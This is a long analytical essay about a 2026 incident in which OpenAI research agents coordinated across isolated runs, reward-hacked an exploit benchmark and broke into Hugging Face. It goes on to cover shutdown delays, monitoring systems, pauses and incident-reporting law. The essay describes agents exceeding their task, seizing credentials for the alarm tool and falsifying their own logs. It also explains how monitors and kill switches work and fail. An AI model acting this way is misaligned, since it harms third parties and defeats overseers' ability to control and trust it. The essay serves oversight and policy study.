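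Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work using its family of models, and they locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Staff then found one more checkpoint from the family, which had been used little, and shut it down on 29 July. A company needs a complete list of where a model's copies are running to withdraw it quickly, and in July OpenAI had no such list to hand, or at least not a reliable one.

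### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been in contact with other agents for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

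The agents' motive was reward hacking. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but thought it would help the group cheat. The attack gained them nothing, because the check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

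OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. This left out the warnings during training in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators had also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response, so the account of who knew what, and why nobody stopped the runs, comes from OpenAI alone.

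The investigators also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had already locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the agents reading the transcripts had lied in their analysis.

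The figures for the scale of the attack are fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Their account of what the agents were thinking relies more on the AI readers, so it is less reliable.

### An outlier or a step towards loss of control

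In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

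But impossible tasks are common in this test, whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research job had already used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. The attack may have been unusually large, but the behaviour behind it had been appearing for weeks and had become more common during training.

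OpenAI also argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the dangerous acts. The instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI tried it on.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them afterwards, when it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction would, very crudely, leave seven attackers instead of 700, and seven agents that share what they find could still do a lot of damage. A flag is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after the security tool correctly flagged the agents on 27 June.

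Others considered the incident far more serious. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack, and complains that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says an OpenAI researcher known as roon seemed spooked. OpenAI's own summary calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a freak event.

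In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but the break-in was real, since Hugging Face had found and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The incident fell short of a full loss of control. Staff at OpenAI succeeded when they finally tried to stop the agents, which were trying to get a better test score rather than lasting freedom. But nobody controlled the agents for eleven days, and on the last day they obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. METR had judged in May that the leading companies' models could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Two months later, hundreds of agents at one of those companies were doing something close to that, which makes the alarmed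 reading of the incident the better one.

### The rules since August

Under new rules published on 18 August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot then establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

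The second limit is the more important change because a run should now stop unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets, if the responders could have told which runs to pause.

The rules also let responders who receive a page end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is writing a protocol that lists who may approve a restart and which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and forbidden coordination between agents. Such a list would have required staff to escalate both the observation in May and the alert in June. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

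OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra, a more capable model, uses tools. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the roughly 20% extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. In an October test, METR found gaps in the monitoring, which OpenAI has since extended, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

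Staff could still undermine the half-hour rule by calling alarms false without knowing whether they are. If the system paged three teams 40 times a day and one person from each team spent the full half hour on every page, the checks would take 60 hours of staff time a day, and tired staff would be tempted to skip them. OpenAI should therefore count how many alarms its teams dismiss and have someone else recheck a sample of them.

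On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert sounded about 12 minutes later and that a staff member acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

| | July incident | 20 September | OpenAI's aim |
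|---|---|---|---|
| From internet access to alert | 11.5 days | 12 minutes | 30 minutes from detection |
| From alert to first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 2.5 hours | 30 minutes, unless the alarm is false |

Detection had improved greatly, but stopping a run still took five times as long as the rules allow for the most serious alarms. Staff who expect a run to stop by itself also need to check that it has.

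OpenAI has since built a central system that, according to its *Control Room*, tracks jobs using models across its research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. As 凤凰网科技 explains, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

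If Control Room breaks, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This is the right default against agents that might attack the controls, but a fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. Managers under pressure may then want a way around the system, which an agent could also use.

Control Room would have helped on 19 July, when responders had to work out which jobs to stop, and on 20 September, when the automatic stop failed. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because the on-call staff had found the right run and decided to let it continue. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started on another company's server could keep running after the agent has stopped.

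## Repairing, restricting, pausing or withdrawing a suspect model

Stopping a run ends the immediate emergency, but the company still has a model it has reason to distrust. Its leaders can train the model further, limit what it may do, pause the training of more capable versions or take the model out of service. They can also replace it with a weaker model designed so that people can follow its reasoning.

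| Response | What it stops | What risk it leaves | Main cost | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training | The behaviour that people noticed | The model may hide the same aims better | Days or weeks of computing | Yes, if it kept the earlier weights |
| Narrower tasks and access | Harm through systems the model can no longer reach | Bad work on the tasks it keeps | Slower work and false alarms | Yes, usually within hours |
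| Pausing training | The arrival of more capable versions | Anything that existing models can already do | Idle computers and later releases | Yes, but it can't recover the lost time |
| Withdrawal, with an older model restored | New actions by the suspect model | Stolen or forgotten copies, and work it has already done | Loss of the model's abilities | Yes, unless it deletes the weights |
| A weaker design that people can read | Hidden reasoning, if the design works | The new model may be misaligned too | Months of work and a less capable product | Yes, and competition will encourage it |

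### How much evidence each response needs

A company needs better evidence for a more expensive response, though often less than its leaders might expect. Suppose that a scheming model left in full use would do as much harm as losing 1,000 days of research. Restricting the model costs 10 days and prevents 60% of the harm, and withdrawing it for good costs 60 days and prevents 95%. If p is the chance that the model schemes, the expected loss from each response is

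cost + p × (share of harm not prevented) × 1,000

The company could also withdraw the model for ten days while investigators examine it. Suppose the company loses 15 days of research by doing this, plus another 45 if investigators find that the model schemes and the withdrawal becomes permanent.

| Response | Expected loss if p = 1% | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in full use | 10 days | 50 days | 200 days |
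| Restrict | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Withdraw for good | 61 days | 63 days | 70 days |
| Withdraw for ten days, then decide | 16 days | 20 days | 34 days |

With these figures, restriction is better than doing nothing once the chance of scheming passes about 1.7%, and permanent withdrawal is better than restriction once that chance passes about 14%. Temporary withdrawal is the best choice above about 1.7%, because the company can reverse it if the model turns out to be harmless.

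However, the last row assumes that the investigators always reach the right answer. If they wrongly cleared half of the schemers and returned them to full use, the expected loss at 20% would rise from 34 days to about 125, which is more than the loss from restricting the model. A company with weak tests should therefore keep some restrictions on a model even after its investigators clear it.

### More training

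Retraining suits a fault that the company understands and has no reason to think the model is hiding, such as careless reporting of results. It is a poor response to suspected scheming because the model may learn to hide the signs that raised suspicion. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki said OpenAI knew its models might learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought and had designed its training to make this less likely. That precaution reduces the risk by an unknown amount.

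Before retraining a suspect model, the company should save a copy of it. The retrained version may no longer show the behaviour that investigators need to study, and without the original they can't tell whether retraining changed the model's aims or only its behaviour.

### Narrower tasks and access

A company can restrict a model even when the evidence is weak, because it can lift the restrictions quickly. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking ability. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. By 1 September it had classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

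Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Other customers would get a version with safeguards against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack. Axios reports that such errors could slow or stop long-running jobs unrelated to computer security.

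These limits work best when the danger comes from what a model can reach, and do much less when the model can cause harm through its assigned work. A company that cuts off a suspect model's internet access but lets it keep writing its successor's training code has left the more important route to harm open. The company should also take the model off that code, alignment research and any job that involves monitoring other models.

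### Withdrawing a hosted model

In April 2025 OpenAI carried out a simple withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated version, released on 25 April, flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. By the 27th staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and the next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

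In its account of the episode in May 2025, OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its tests and a trial with users looked good. Discounting this early warning did limited damage because the release was easy to reverse.

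Withdrawing the model was easy because OpenAI hosted it. ChatGPT users' messages go to computers that OpenAI controls, which run the model and send back only the answer, so users never have the weights. To withdraw a version, OpenAI sends new messages to a different set of weights, and every user switches models without doing anything.

Users may still object to a model's withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests led it to restore access to GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A company withdrawing a model for safety reasons would face the same pressure, and it probably couldn't show most users that anything was wrong.

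A model suspected of misalignment needs a more thorough withdrawal than one that flatters users. The company has to find every copy, including checkpoints and models derived from it, then lock the weights away, as OpenAI did with one model family in July 2026. The weights should be kept rather than deleted because investigators may need to question the model later. Investigators should be able to do this on isolated computers, which the outside team in the Hugging Face case was unable to do.

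### Why published weights cannot be recalled

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can later take down its download page, change the licence and warn people to stop using the model, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards and share the altered versions.

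Meta kept little control over its LLaMA model even though it limited the release. In February 2023 it offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take down material that helped people get the files, but the model continued to circulate.

Publishing a model's weights is the one release decision that a developer can't undo after finding a fault. A company that is unsure about a model can host it for some months, watch how it behaves, and publish the weights later. The evidence for publishing should therefore cover what the model might do after someone removes its safeguards, as well as faults so rare that they appear only after millions of uses.

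Open weights have a safety benefit because outside researchers can examine the model's internals without needing the developer's permission. But a developer could get much of that benefit by giving selected researchers access to the weights on its own computers.

Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer may not know it has happened. A company that relies on being able to withdraw a model must therefore prevent anyone else, and the model itself, from obtaining a copy of the weights.

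### A weaker model that people can read

After withdrawing a model, the company is left with an older, less capable one. It can then try to build a replacement that reasons in plain language, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1 in AI 2027.

This response addresses the cause of the company's uncertainty, because people could see more of the new model's thinking. It doesn't improve the model's goals. If the developers reuse the rewards that produced the first model's fault, the new model may have the same fault, but they would be able to see it in the model's thinking, which is still a considerable improvement.

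It is also the hardest response to sustain. The company must fund months of work and then accept a weaker model for as long as competitors use designs that nobody can read. The UK's AISI found in December 2026 that models were becoming harder to monitor even without a deliberate change of design, so a company might have to give up more capability each year to keep its models readable. Its leaders would accept that only if they had strong evidence of scheming or if a rule also bound their rivals.

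### The pauses of 2026

Pausing training does not affect a model already in use, but it delays more capable models while the company improves its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced two pauses or delays.

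| Company and announcement | Work paused | Trigger | Length | What it said about restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | The largest run needed more evidence of alignment from smaller ones |
| Anthropic, about 1 September | Some training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | "Several weeks" | It described new controls on its test environments |
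| OpenAI, about 25 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got onto the internet | 20 September to 1 October | It had to be confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; a higher standard that it had set itself | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of the weights and alignment had to improve |

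Press reports and company statements often give different dates, mainly because companies tended to announce pauses after starting them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported on 18 August that OpenAI "is pausing" some work. But OpenAI's statement that day described the two-week pause in the past tense, and OpenAI later said it came after the Hugging Face incident. The pause was probably over, or nearly over, when the public heard of it.

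According to its August announcement, OpenAI responded to the incident by immediately stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. On 7 August it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and much of that work was still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, so that the research most likely to show whether the model was safe was delayed least.

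The largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI later wrote that it had held back some larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for more than two weeks. According to The Next Web, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected later releases. Customers would therefore have noticed little at first.

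Anthropic's first pause is harder to date. On 14 August it said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. On 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had that week revealed a pause of several weeks. A pause that began after 14 August would have lasted less than three weeks by then, so Anthropic may already have been pausing some training when it made that statement.

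The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The risk report described the position on 15 July, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, and a company can pause when its rules don't require it to. But outsiders who relied on the August statement would have been misled about what Anthropic was doing. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by AISI. Anthropic found that the model continued to believe it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet.

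Reports of OpenAI's September pause differ on its date and cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In November, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September and attributed it to the research model that had gained limited internet access. Lotz gives the same cause. The Associated Press most likely mistook the date of the announcement for the date of the decision, and the timing made the website incidents look like the cause.

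Anthropic's delay in November was the first of the four pauses to happen without an incident prompting it. After the earlier pauses, the OpenAI researcher known as roon had written, "Next time let's do it proactively". Amodei described the delay similarly, saying Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

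### What the pauses bought

OpenAI used its August pause to isolate its research jobs more strongly and extend its monitoring. It changed its network controls so that breaching one job or service shouldn't be enough to open a route to the internet. A month later, containment failed again when an agent in training got onto the internet.

The September pause led to a simpler remedy. OpenAI now runs frontier training without an internet connection, and the job is supposed to stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Cutting the connection removes many routes that OpenAI would otherwise have had to find and close one by one. It might have done this in August if it had responded to the first failure by removing access instead of looking for a safer way to provide it.

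Anthropic changed its defences too. According to Nolan, it built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That transfer began in April, well before the pause, so it was not a result of the pause.

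The pauses improved security much more than they delayed dangerous capabilities. Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that the company puts off the pretraining run but keeps doing research with its existing AI models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

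As with the 14-day wait, the company loses only the new model's extra help, and faster research later makes that loss even smaller. If the company falls ten days behind at its present pace without that help, it can do the missed work in two and a half days once research is four times as fast.

A delay repeated with every model adds up to more than a single delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same group's model to waiting periods like Anthropic's. They found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months.

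Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate because they are measuring different things. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, even if its research hardly slows and dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, giving everyone else very little extra time.

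Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up even that much. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for the next stage of their training. Jacob Young replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be dangerous for Anthropic, because an employee would probably expose it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a shift of computers from one stage to another might look normal to most employees. An outside assessor could settle the question if they could see how Anthropic used its computers before and during the delay.

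The better reply to Lifland's estimate is that there were other purposes besides buying time. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, points out that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, and is improving the security of its weights. If that security prevents a theft, the company can still withdraw the model, which a delay of a few days would not ensure.

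Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the company's pause a possible guide for later cases. She argued in August that a pause should last long enough for a company to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted more, telling Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions.

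Adler's criticism fits the record of 2026. In each of the four pauses, the company that imposed it decided, or will decide, when it has done enough to resume. The pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks without collapsing. Three of the four followed a visible failure, so it is less clear whether a company would stop over the ambiguous evidence that a scheming model would leave.

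### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's slowdown over Astra came from its written rules. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August OpenAI applied this rule before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. Such a rule has to be applied before the company is sure if the safeguards are to be in place in time.

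OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. The people who can overrule the advisers are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

The rule also depends on what a model can do, so signs of scheming in a less capable model would not trigger it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers OpenAI's released models and applies to internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades oversight.

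On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dated from 2023, when the risks were still theoretical. It now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Under its 28 September safety-case guidelines, evidence of misalignment can now stop a training run, and the head of safety can stop one without the chief executive's agreement. But OpenAI is still working on the framework that would make these guidelines settled rules.

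In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though its conduct later became stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's argument that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race on.

RogerDearnaley puts numbers on a version of this argument. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but each company can choose its own numbers, and if every company trusts itself more than its rivals, they will all continue. The argument also applies much better to stopping permanently than to a six-week delay.

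Employees of the companies described the same difficulty in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field.

Anthropic's November delay shows that the company is still willing to slow down temporarily on its own. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. But the leaders who set that standard can lower it, and neither statement includes a measurement outsiders could use to tell when Anthropic should stop or restart.

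Under Pachocki's proposal for "common limits", as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A company then couldn't justify a restart merely by saying it felt confident.

Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks of a limit based on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became much more capable or began to cheat. During reinforcement learning, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had become more prone to forbidden contact, which a limit on pretraining loss would not have detected.

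## How governments would find out and what they could order

In each of the four pauses of 2026, the company with the problem decided when to resume. A government could overrule that decision only if it learned of the problem in time and had the legal power to act.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Officials can learn about a misaligned model from their own tests, from reports that developers must file, or from employees, victims, journalists and intelligence agencies. In 2026, officials depended mostly on victims, journalists and voluntary disclosures by companies.

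| Route | What it revealed in 2026 | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing institute | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI test | Late July |
| Mandatory incident report | No publicly known case | – |
| Employees | OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor | After OpenAI had dismissed the researchers who mentioned it |
| Victim | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July, three days after the attack ended |
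| Journalists | OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May | More than three months later |
| Intelligence agencies | No publicly known case | – |

The victim, Hugging Face, was the fastest source of information. KQED reports that it detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. But a victim can report only harm it notices. If a model quietly corrupted its developer's alignment research, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, nobody outside the company would have anything to report.

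Journalists and outside researchers found other cases much later. Reuters uncovered the hijacking of the German website, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The evaluation group Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education site, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when KQED reported it in September.

Intelligence agencies would matter most for a model in another country, because its developer has no duty to report anything to US or EU authorities. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants US agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor computing power remotely.

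### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
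- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
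- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first item leaves a gap because a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The company in AI 2027 would not have to report China's theft of Agent-2, even though it could no longer withdraw the model once China had a copy.

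A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incidents during internal use must be reported too. The form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use.

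Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these confidential summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have these duties, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers in late January, and of the two, only OpenAI was known to exceed the revenue threshold.

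New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to match California's law, and it defines an incident the same way. According to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. New York's regulator can also write detailed rules, which California's emergency office mostly cannot.

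The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt.

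The deadline starts running when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report must cover the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
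| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | The code covers a model's whole life, but the law's reach before release is in dispute |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

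### Why the July attack was below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four reporting categories require physical injury or enormous damage, and the attack caused neither, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply.

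Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but they could not tell from the public facts whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because an attack that causes limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths.

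The case for deception became much stronger after Snow spoke. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI itself has called the incident a warning shot, which supports the argument that it met the condition about catastrophic risk. A lawyer could now reasonably argue that the fourth category applied, but the emergency office took its position before the best evidence was available.

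The definition has a basic flaw, because a developer cannot know whether it must report an incident until it has established whether its model was deceptive and what that implies about catastrophe. An incident report should help the government investigate those same questions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's own staff analyse each incident and decide whether it is reportable.

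A broader definition might have given the state a warning before the attack. The next table shows when a report would have been due if each warning inside OpenAI had counted and all three sets of deadlines had applied. The EU column uses the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| What OpenAI staff knew | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents were online and exchanging messages | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
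| 27 June: agents were moving through the internal network | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July: someone had taken over an internal service | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The agents first took data from Hugging Face on 11 July. All three earlier warnings would have reached the government before then under New York's deadline, but only the May warning would have under California's. An early report would have helped only if an official had understood it and called OpenAI. A call asking whether the agents were still in contact might have alerted the leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July to the May and June observations.

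Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They would let a company send a simple notice while still containing the problem and give details later. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until something serious has happened. A wider reporting duty would produce many reports of trivial events, so an agency would need enough technical staff to pick out the important ones.

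In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had opposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July attack.

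Enforcement of the existing law is also uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A month later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* on a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a leading AI company.

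A charitable view of SB 53 is that California passed it to find out what laws it needs. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes it as a way to generate evidence when acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. By that standard the law has had one useful result, because California learned in July that the reporting rules have a serious gap. But it learned this from an incident that the law hadn't required anyone to report.

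### Protection for employees

Employees could tell the government about problems that a company isn't required to report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

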